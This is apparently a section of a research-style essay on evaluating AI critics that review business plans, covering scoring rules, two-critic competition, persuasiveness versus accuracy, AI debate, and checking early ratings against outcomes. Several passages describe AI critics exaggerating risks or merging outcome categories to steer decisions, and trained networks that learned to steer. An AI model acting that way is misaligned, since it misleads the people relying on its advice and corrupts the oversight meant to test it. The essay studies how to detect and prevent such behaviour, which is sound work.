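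Suppose the mayor books the hall if the stated chance of rain is at least 40%, and the forecaster believes it is 30%. Claiming 40% raises the forecaster's expected Brier loss by only 0.01, so a forecaster who values the booking at 0.05 gains by lying. The mayor can remove the incentive by deducting 0.05 from the forecaster's score whenever she books the hall. Boutilier proves that every proper payment rule in this setting is an ordinary proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision.

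If the mayor knows the benefit only to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. With δ = 0.005 and the Brier score, the best lie is at most 10 percentage points from the truth. Such a lie changes the decision only when the forecaster's belief is close to the mayor's threshold, where the two venues are about equally good for her. The mayor could also keep the threshold secret, which would weaken the incentive to lie but not remove it.

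An AI critic supplied by the retailer's old payment provider would have a similar stake in stopping the switch. The retailer might be able to estimate the value of the lost contract, but it would struggle to work out how much the prospect of losing it had influenced the critic's training. Boutilier also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. That holds for the mayor's ceremony, because its location doesn't change the weather, but the switch can overrun only if the retailer attempts it. Even if the retailer deducted exactly the right amount, the critic could still exaggerate its objections to plans that the retailer then drops. It is simpler to choose a critic from a supplier with nothing to gain.

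### Scoring two critics against each other

Hudson's solution uses two forecasters with the same information. Each predicts the outcome of every option. After the decision-maker takes one option, each forecaster receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. An easily predictable option raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the decision towards it.

When the forecasters disagree about an option, the decision-maker acts on the more favourable forecast. Suppose both forecasters in the energy example know the true chances of success, which are 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. If one says wind cannot succeed, the company still invests in wind because it relies on the other's forecast of 2/5, and the liar expects to lose 0.32 points to its rival. If one claims solar has a 90% chance, the company invests in solar, and the liar expects to lose 0.64 points.

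Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the best option and receives honest forecasts for it in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where neither forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so a developer who wants this result has to choose that kind of rule deliberately.

The assumption that both critics have the same information is a serious weakness when they are judging plans. Suppose one critic has read the 11-hour trial log and puts the risk of an overrun at 70%, while the other has not read it and puts the risk at 40%. Under the rule, the retailer acts on the 40% and ignores the kind of warning it wanted a critic for. Averaging the two forecasts also works in Hudson's theory, at least for a decision-maker who maximises expected value, but the average of 55% is still too low if the first critic is right.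 Both critics should therefore receive the same documents. Even then, if they share a mistake, their scores will cancel and nobody will notice the mistake.

The forecasts for rejected plans also remain weak evidence. When a critic can predict that the retailer will drop a plan, it has no incentive to lie about that plan, but no strict incentive to be accurate either. Hudson shows that the retailer can fix this by sometimes choosing at random, without ever choosing a catastrophic option. It needs to randomise only among options it would be willing to try if it knew the truth.

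Hudson compared ordinary and zero-sum scoring using small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let each network benefit from influencing the decision. Under ordinary scoring, the networks became most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose both for the chosen action and across all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also reduced steering in networks that had already learned to steer the decision.

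The experiment shows that critics scored in the ordinary way can learn to steer when training rewards steering, and that competition can prevent this. It doesn't show how often commercial critics learn to steer, because their developers may never train them on the consequences of their own advice.

### Accurate figures that hide the important difference

Critics can also mislead by choosing which outcomes to predict. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software:

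| Outcome | Value to the company | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.60 against 7.45. But a forecaster could merge the two kinds of failure and correctly report a 30% chance of failure for the old software and 25% for the new. If the company then assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely, the old software seems worth 7.10 and the new software about 7.83, so the company wrongly chooses the new software.

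Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably stop a single forecaster from doing this while also rewarding it for being brief. The shortest report sometimes contains everything that matters, and the company can't identify those cases without asking for the details. Their solution is to add a second forecaster that may split the outcomes further. If the extra detail changes the decision, the second forecaster gains and the first loses more than it could have earned by being brief. In another version, the first forecaster can reply with further detail that changes the decision back.

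They applied the method to language models that chose a small set of tests to help a weaker model decide which of two programs was better. Similarly, a retailer could ask a second critic to break down a phrase such as "payment failures" wherever that would change the decision. The theory again assumes that both forecasters have the same beliefs and know how the decision-maker chooses.

### Separating recommendations from forecasts

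A simpler approach is to give the two jobs to different systems. The first recommends an option and is rewarded according to how well things turn out. The retailer always follows its recommendation. The second system forecasts the outcome of the recommended option and is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. Because its forecast can't change the decision, it has no incentive to exaggerate. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a similar arrangement, in which one expert knows the best option and can't be overruled, so the decision-maker can safely use the Brier score for the other expert. The two systems don't need to have the same information.

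The drawback is that the retailer can't use the forecast to make the decision. If the retailer reads a 70% chance of an overrun and cancels the switch, the forecaster again influences whether anyone tests its forecast. Showing the forecasts to the recommending system first creates the same problem, because the forecaster could then mislead that system instead of the retailer.

This drawback matters less when the purpose is to evaluate a critic. If the evaluator hides the critic's probabilities from the retailer, as the previous section suggested for low-stakes plans, ordinary scoring is enough. The evaluator could also run two copies of the critic on the same plan, telling one that the board will see its forecast before deciding and the other that the board has already decided. If the first copy consistently estimates higher risks across many plans, the critic is probably exaggerating to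 influence the board. If the two copies agree, that is reassuring only to the extent that they believed the evaluator.

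## Separating accuracy from persuasiveness

If the board changes its plan after reading objection A, the evaluator learns that the objection was persuasive. *Persuasiveness* is how much an objection influences the decision-maker, whether or not it is correct. Even a critic that isn't trying to steer the decision to improve its own score can mislead the board, because it may argue convincingly for something it has honestly gotten wrong. To measure accuracy and persuasiveness separately, the evaluator has to know which objections are correct and observe how people respond to both correct and incorrect ones.

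### Acceptance rates, ratings and changed minds

The share of a critic's objections that managers accept is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor guide to accuracy because people also accept false objections. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether claims about Covid-19 were true and then discussed each claim with an AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen answer. In about half of the sessions, the adviser disputed the person's first answer, much as a critic disputes a plan. In those sessions, people switched answers 74.7% of the time when the adviser was right and 50.7% of the time when it was wrong.

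At those rates, managers would accept 72% of the objections from a critic that is right nine times in ten, and 63% from one that is right half the time. The two critics differ by 40 points in precision but by less than 10 in acceptance, and the worse critic might close the gap in acceptance with better writing.

Managers may also accept an objection because they already agreed with it. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. If an AI critic does the same, its acceptance rate partly measures how well its objections match the doubts managers already had.

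People's ratings of an adviser are no better as a measure of accuracy, and may not even reflect how much the adviser influenced them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

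Counting how often people change their minds measures influence, but people can switch to wrong answers as well as right ones. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants switched answers in more than a third of the sessions with a single adviser, yet the share of correct answers fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

### The crossed experiment

A better test varies two things independently: whether the objection is correct and how persuasive its wording is. For objection A, the evaluator could prepare two sets of documents for the same plan. In one, the log of the last trial records an 11-hour copy, and in the other a 5-hour copy. The sentence "The plan allows 6 hours to copy the database, but the last trial took 11" is then correct for the first set and false for the second, with no difference in wording. The evaluator also writes a more persuasive version that adds no evidence:

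> Anyone who has run a switch like this will recognise the mistake. The plan allows a mere 6 hours for a copy that took 11 last time, and no careful board would approve it.

That gives four combinations. The evaluator assigns them to participants at random and never shows a participant the same plan twice. Participants read the plan and its documents, estimate the probability that the plan allows too little time, then read the objection and estimate it again. Without the first estimate, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the objection persuaded a reader or the reader already had doubts.

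Random assignment of tone matters because a critic may write most forcefully about the objections it has the best evidence for. Its forceful objections would then be correct more often than its others, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether readers were responding to the evidence or the tone.

Suppose participants' estimates move towards the objection by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Plain wording | Persuasive wording |
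|---|---|---|
| Correct objection | 25 | 35 |
| Incorrect objection | 10 | 28 |

Persuasive wording moves people's estimates 14 points further on average. It also narrows the gap between the effects of correct and incorrect objections from 15 points to 7, so it helps incorrect objections more than correct ones. Another group should read the plan twice without seeing any objection, because rereading alone can change people's estimates.

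*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. An AI adviser then argued for the right or the wrong answer on five of the questions, and participants answered those five again. In one experiment, some participants talked with the adviser while others saw only a hint stating its answer.

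Correct advice was little more persuasive than incorrect advice. In the first experiment, advisers that had been right four times in a row moved people's confidence about 46 points towards false claims, compared with 45 points over true and false claims together, although these figures come from only 24 and 40 people. Across the four experiments, correct advice was more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Conversations were much more persuasive than bare hints, and correct hints were no more persuasive than incorrect ones.

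Participants learned which advisers to trust when they saw the right answer after each question. They followed advisers with a perfect record 67% of the time and advisers that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, and the two kinds of adviser were about equally persuasive. Managers reading predictions such as B mostly don't get that feedback, because outcomes take months to arrive and dropped plans never produce any.

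The questions were hard: people in a pretest got only 47% right, when guessing would give 50%. The participants were also not allowed to look anything up. A retailer's engineer, however, can check the trial log. Correct objections may therefore have a larger advantage when they concern facts, as in A, than when they concern predictions, as in B, so the evaluator should report the two kinds separately.

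### Better judgement or more rejections

The evaluator can also ask whether the critic helps people judge whole plans. Suppose participants see a mixture of flawed and sound plans, some with the critic's review and some without:

| | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the critic | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| With the critic | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

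The critic looks successful if you read only the first column. The last two columns come from *signal detection theory*, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to favor one answer. The theory assumes that each plan gives the reader an impression of how bad it is. Flawed plans look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, and the reader rejects any plan that looks worse than some limit. *Sensitivity*, or *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of flawed and sound plans, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, or *c*, is the position of the limit relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative *c* means the reader rejects plans readily.

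Let *z*(*x*) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share *x* of the area below it, so *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.7) = 0.524. If *H* is the share of flawed plans that people reject and *F* the share of sound ones, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Without the critic, *d′* = 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05, and *c* = 0 because the two terms cancel. With the critic, *d′* = 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03 and *c* = −½(1.282 + 0.253) = −0.77. People became more willing to reject plans but no better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. They could have rejected 90% of the flawed plans and 59% of the sound ones without the critic, just by being stricter. If the critic had raised rejections of flawed plans to 90% but left rejections of sound plans at 30%, *d′* would have risen to 1.81.

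The share of correct decisions can't show whether the critic has improved people's judgement, because it also depends on how many plans are flawed. If half the plans are flawed, the critic lowers the share from 70% to 65%. If four in five are flawed, the critic raises the share from 70% to 80%, even though nobody's judgement has improved.

Rejecting more plans may still be worthwhile. If half the plans are flawed, the change does more good than harm whenever approving a flawed plan is more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a sound one. But the retailer could have gotten almost all of that benefit by telling its managers to be stricter.

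A small experiment can easily miss a real improvement in *d′*. With 100 judgements of flawed plans and 100 of sound ones in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the change in *d′* is about 0.55, even if the judgements are independent. A critic that raised the rejection rate for flawed plans from 70% to 78% and lowered the rate for sound plans from 30% to 22% would raise *d′* by only 0.5. With 1,000 judgements of each kind, the margin falls to about 0.18. The formulas also assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, so the evaluator should publish the rejection rates along with *d′* and *c*.

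### How plausible explanations affect AI judges

The same calculation works for AI systems that mark objections. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI judges whether answers to questions about images were correct. The images included medical scans and charts. The researchers kept each image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation that came with the answer. On average, the judges rejected these shares:

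| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An explanation made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. The average *d′* rose by less than 0.1, within the margin of error. The criterion *c*, as defined above, rose by 0.39 to 0.45, towards acceptance (Cai and colleagues use the opposite sign). The rate at which the judges rejected wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points, but overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because they also accepted more correct answers.

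The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, and how rhetorical they sounded made no difference to how well they worked. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, while packing the text with information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. Cai and colleagues adapted the information technique from a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who research political persuasion by AI. Text that could have accompanied any answer made the judges slightly more likely to reject the answer. They were swayed by specific, relevant support for it, and a good objection contains the same kind of support.

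An AI system that marks objections will therefore probably be too generous to critics that explain themselves well. The size of the effect varies by judge. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation, and Luna also became better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Image questions are very different from business plans, so an evaluator should run the same comparison on objections, with and without their arguments, before relying on an AI marker.

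### When neither choice is wrong

Experts who read a critic's objections may seem harder to sway than students or AI judges. In a randomised trial published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*) asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. The specialists had to make four analytical choices, including whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip, which the participants didn't know about, decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

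They followed the agent on 86% of the analytical choices, when chance would give 50%, so an option was chosen about 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

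Both options were defensible every time, so the trial measures the agent's influence, not whether participants made worse decisions. An analyst with no strong view may reasonably take the agent's suggestion. But the trial does show that an evaluator can't learn how much a critic influenced people by asking them. When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

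The trial may overstate how far a company's own experts would follow a critic. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press account, notes that the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and that nearly a third had at most two years' experience of such analysis. The researchers had also told the agent to take a side, but without that instruction it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent also tends to favor certain options.

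### When the advice is wrong

Experiments designed so that the advice is wrong can show harm as well as influence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The AI system almost always got these questions wrong.

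In the first experiment, 36% of people declined without AI, compared with 6% of those who could consult it. In the second, the researchers replaced the live system with incorrect answers written in advance, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. A later experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. Participants answered correctly 28% of the time without AI and 10% with it, but their average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and about 76 with it.

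Paying 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little. Participants with access to AI consulted it less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, but they still declined only 2% of the time. In the final experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an AI review of a plan might, and people with nothing at stake declined 1% of the time instead of 35%.

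These results come from trivia that participants could not check, so they don't predict how often a board will believe a false objection. But they suggest that a manager who would otherwise have said "we don't know, so let's run another rehearsal" may settle for the critic's answer instead. The crossed experiment would miss this effect if participants could only approve or reject a plan, so the evaluator should also offer "can't tell" and count how often people choose it with and without the critic. A rise in managers' confidence should not count in the critic's favour.

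### Whether an opposing voice helps

A board that hears only from the critic gets one side of the argument. In an *AI debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and a single advocate on claims about unfamiliar technologies. People chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange with one or two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, accuracy did not change significantly (51.25% before, 48.75% after). The debate group started lower, so it had more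 room to improve, and its final accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, which used the older GPT-4o, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. It helped mainly by protecting correct beliefs. Among people with mainstream views on Covid-19, a correct answer became incorrect in 22.9% of single-adviser sessions and 8.6% of debates. Among people with sceptical views, debate had no significant advantage over the single adviser.

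Both comparisons may be unfair to a good critic, because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. From Rahman and colleagues' breakdown, one can calculate that people ended up correct in 83.9% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37.4% when it was wrong. If an adviser is right with probability *p*, and people respond to it in the same way, their expected accuracy is

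37.4% + 46.5% × *p*.

The formula gives 70.1%, the same as debate, when *p* is about 70%, so a single adviser that is right more often than that would do better than the debate did. GPT-5.2's precision in marking *Nature* papers was 86%, for which the formula gives 77%. This calculation is rough because the two tasks are very different, but it suggests that an opposing voice is most valuable when nobody knows how accurate the critic is.

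*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a format closer to plan review. One AI system solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. A second, the critic, could agree or object, whereas the debaters in the other two studies had to defend the answer they were given. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the answer was correct.

Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, by about 7 to 16 points on a version of F1 that averages the scores for correct and incorrect answers. In these cases, the judges endorsed fewer wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as before, so they were better at telling the two apart. The critics' mistakes were mostly failures to object to wrong answers. Invented objections, which had been a problem with CriticGPT, were less common.

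In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument without checking it. In one of them, when judges reached a correct verdict, they had worked through the problem themselves 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. A board could similarly stop opening the trial log because it assumes the critic has read it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and code is easier to check than a plan. Still, an evaluator can measure how often managers open the documents an objection cites, with and without the critic's argument.

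### Assessing the remedies

The first remedy is to rewrite every objection in the same plain style before anyone judges it. Someone who doesn't know which objections are correct could reduce each one to a claim, the evidence for it and a probability. This makes critics easier to compare because none gains from a better style. Rewriting won't stop false objections from persuading people, since plain justifications misled Cai and colleagues' AI judges as much as persuasive arguments did. The rewriter should therefore cut the argument down to evidence that the reader can look up, such as the page of the trial log. They also have to keep the meaning intact, which is hard, as the rewriting errors in Song and colleagues' system showed. To measure how much style affects participants' judgments, the evaluator can show the original wording to a random half of them and compare the two halves.

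Hiding the source of an objection can help keep evaluators from judging it by who made it. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The AI and human advisers also wrote different messages, so the label may explain only part of the gap. An objection can still influence evaluators when its source has no authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that checked whether software agents had completed their tasks. When the researchers added a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work but thought it might be incomplete, 4% to 15% of the judges' correct verdicts became incorrect, depending on the set of tasks.

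During an evaluation, the people who mark objections shouldn't know which critic wrote them, since hiding the source does little harm. In everyday use, hiding the source also hides the critic's track record, which managers have good reason to consider. Jones and colleagues' participants made much better use of advisers once they could see how often each had been right. The retailer should tell its managers how often the critic's objections of each kind have proved correct, and leave out details such as the model's name or reputation.

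A third option is to have people mark the claims, or write down their own opinion of the plan, before they read the argument. The two probably don't work equally well. Recording managers' opinions first lets the evaluator see whether they change later, but it may not prevent the change. In the Anthropic trial, according to KIberblick, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position in 77% of decisions. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they still switched 60% of the time. Cai and colleagues likewise found that having AI judges solve the problem first gave limited protection, which varied from judge to judge.

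Alternatively, someone can check the factual claims before anyone reads the argument built on them. For objection A, an engineer would receive only its two factual claims and check each against the documents. The board would then have a result that, unlike an opinion, a good argument can't change. Elasky and colleagues' results are consistent with this approach, since critics helped only where the judges checked the claims. No one can check objection B this way before the weekend, so checking facts first can protect the board from false factual claims but not from a badly exaggerated probability.

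The last remedy is to let someone reply to the objections. Debate experiments support this for human readers, and a short exchange is probably enough. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, where the critic helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. The person who wrote the plan knows it best but wants it approved, so the retailer could ask a second AI system to write the best honest defence and concede any point it can't answer. After reading both sides, board members should probably judge separately and then vote. When Carro and colleagues combined people's individual judgements after a debate by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate afterwards left individuals' accuracy almost unchanged.

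A reply defending the plan can also lead the board to dismiss a correct objection. The evaluator can test for this by adding the reply to the crossed experiment as a third factor, so that half of the correct objections and half of the incorrect ones come with a reply. If the reply lowers acceptance of both kinds equally, it has only made the board less willing to reject plans. The reply is worth keeping if it raises *d′*, which measures how well the board distinguishes correct objections from incorrect ones.

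## Whether early assessments agree with later outcomes

Suppose three engineers read objection B on the Friday before the switch and find it convincing. They may turn out to be wrong by Monday. Their opinion helps the retailer only if predictions that experts find convincing come true more often than other predictions, or if the critics that experts prefer are more accurate than other critics.

Researchers usually check AI judges against experts rather than outcomes. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and three experts scored 72 research ideas. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57). In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 14 AI judges matched experts' preferences between research proposals only 60% to 73% of the time. Even high agreement with experts would be weak evidence of accuracy. For example, if a judge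 correlates at 0.59 with experts, and the experts correlate at 0.3 with outcomes, the judge's correlation with outcomes could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.95.

### How to run the test

1. Before the plan starts, experts or AI judges mark each prediction, and the evaluator stores the marks where nobody can change them.
2. The evaluator keeps the marks from the decision-maker. An expert who tells the board that B is convincing has in effect raised the objection again, and the board may change the plan.
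3. The retailer carries out the plan. The evaluator sets aside predictions about plans that changed or never started.
4. A judge who has seen neither the marks nor the critic's probabilities settles each prediction by its written criterion.
5. The evaluator compares the marks with the outcomes, first for single objections and then for whole critics.

Suppose 60 plans went ahead unchanged, with five predictions about each:

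| Experts' mark | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Unconvincing | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The experts' marks seem somewhat informative, although most of the problems they marked "convincing" never occurred. But the 15-point gap could arise only because some kinds of problem are more common than others, which can also help a critic distinguish problems that occur from those that don't. The evaluator should therefore compare marks within each kind of problem. It would be better still if the experts stated probabilities, which the evaluator can score by how much they improve on predictions from the base rate alone.

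How well expert marks agree with later outcomes can depend on whether the evaluator compares critics or single objections. Suppose 60% of one critic's predictions come true and 40% of another's, and the experts find everything the first critic writes convincing because it writes well. Their marks will then be higher for the better critic, but no higher for its correct predictions than for its incorrect ones. Comparing critics also requires many of them. The correlation between expert marks and later accuracy has to exceed about 0.88 with five critics, or about 0.63 with ten, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

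### Research ideas before and after execution

The best evidence on early ratings comes from research ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that experts had already rated. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher received an idea at random within their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers then rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The ratings ran from 1 to 10:

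| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the projects were carried out, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though with 43 projects those differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Someone choosing between the two sources by their early ratings would have chosen the AI system, but the scores of the finished projects did not support that choice.

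Early ratings also did not predict the later ratings of individual ideas well. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones, and for the AI ideas' excitement scores it was −0.32. These estimates are imprecise, and the true correlation for overall scores could plausibly be as high as 0.3 for the AI ideas and nearly 0.6 for the human ones. Each score also averages only a few reviews, which adds noise that pulls the correlations towards zero.

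These results are more trustworthy than those of most comparisons of this kind because the researchers were randomly assigned ideas, so they couldn't carry out only the ones they liked, and because they had to keep each idea's core method. They could change only experimental details, which they did about three times per idea. For six AI ideas, they replaced a planned study using human raters with an automatic one, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

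The reviewers' comments suggest why the early ratings failed. Before the work began, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote that the idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Early reviewers almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons, high costs and poor generalisation, which later reviewers noticed once they had seen results. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. A checker could have caught that before the work began, just as an engineer can check the trial log behind objection A.

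These reviewers rated ideas rather than objections, so the study is better evidence about what early reviewers miss than about whether the objections they raise are correct. The later scores are also opinions, though they are about completed experiments.

### Forecasting which ideas and ventures succeed

A developer can also train an AI judge on outcomes instead of experts' opinions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language-processing tasks and trained small models to predict which idea in each pair had scored higher on a given benchmark. On 869 pairs kept out of training, the best model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training.

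A model got credit for a pair only if it chose the right idea in both orders of presentation. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25%, while one that picked an idea at random once per pair and kept that choice would score 50%.

The main test doesn't measure how well the models predict the future, because its ideas came from the same years as the training ideas. On 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 or later, the best model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Memorisation may explain the drop, but so could the unfamiliar fields and the inclusion of near-ties, which the main test left out. Still, both scores are below the 50% that a consistent random guesser would get, so they are weak evidence of forecasting skill.

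Training on outcomes didn't guarantee good reasons either. One version that had to explain its choices reached 71% on the main test, but its explanations often became superficial remarks, such as that one idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates.

The closest test on business plans is a forecasting tournament described in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). Forecasters read anonymous 500-word summaries of 30 technology ventures that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and predicted which would raise the most. The researchers put the forecasts in a public archive before the results were known. The best AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated with the final one at 0.74. The correlations for three investors with business-school training ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the combined ranking of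 346 managers correlated at 0.19. A company that had asked one of these investors to grade its AI critic's predictions would have had no way of knowing whether it had picked the most accurate of the three.

The choice of outcome also mattered. The managers' ranking was worse than the best investor's overall, but their top five ventures raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the investor's raised 50%. An evaluator can find that the critic who is right most often isn't the one who is right about the most harmful problems. The evaluator should decide which result matters before seeing the outcomes. The tournament tested only rankings, so it doesn't show whether anyone's specific doubts about a venture were correct. In a second sample of 26 ventures, the order of the AI models was only moderately similar to their order in the first.

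### Reviews of grants and published findings

No published study seems to have compared early assessments of individual objections to organisations' plans with the final outcomes. Grant review comes closest in form, since reviewers criticise a research plan before anyone carries it out. But funders act on the criticism, so the outcome is no longer a fair test of whether it was accurate.

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) covers 39,337 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The agency funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of those had scores in the best 30%. Its institutes also negotiated with applicants to fix problems that reviewers had raised, but the original scores stayed on file. A project with a poor score may therefore have succeeded because the applicants fixed problems that the reviewers had correctly identified.

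Even a good predictor can look weak if we examine only the cases it scored best. Lindner and Nakamura cite a test for trainee pilots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with passing the course, but only 0.18 among the 13% of trainees with the best scores.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) found that scores barely separated productive from unproductive projects among 102,740 funded grants. This finding is hard to interpret because all of those grants had scores in the best 20%. Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* found almost no correlation between reviewers' scores and later publications. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* found that better-scored grants received more citations, though with wide variation.

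Citations are a doubtful measure of success. *Science of science* (2022) points out that publication in a prestigious journal itself increases a paper's citations, so reviewers who help a paper get accepted also make their own predictions more likely to come true. The Unjournal plans to have AI evaluators predict which tier of journal will publish a paper. That prediction is easy to check, but it tests whether the AI system can anticipate editors' decisions, which may not depend on whether the system's criticisms are correct.

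Replication studies, which repeat an experiment to see whether the result holds up, offer a clearer outcome. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asked 25 people to judge whether 25 published findings would replicate and to explain their reasoning. The participants classified 84% of the findings correctly, and those who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate. This study comes closest to connecting stated reasons with results, but it doesn't show which of a person's reasons were right.

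The replications had already taken place, so the organisers removed findings that had been in the news and asked anyone who knew a result to stay out of the discussion. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* used a similar method but checked the judgements against 29 new replications. Experienced participants classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%. Chance or a harder subject may explain some of the drop from 84%, but the drop is a reason to prefer outcomes that nobody could have known.

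### Testing on past plans

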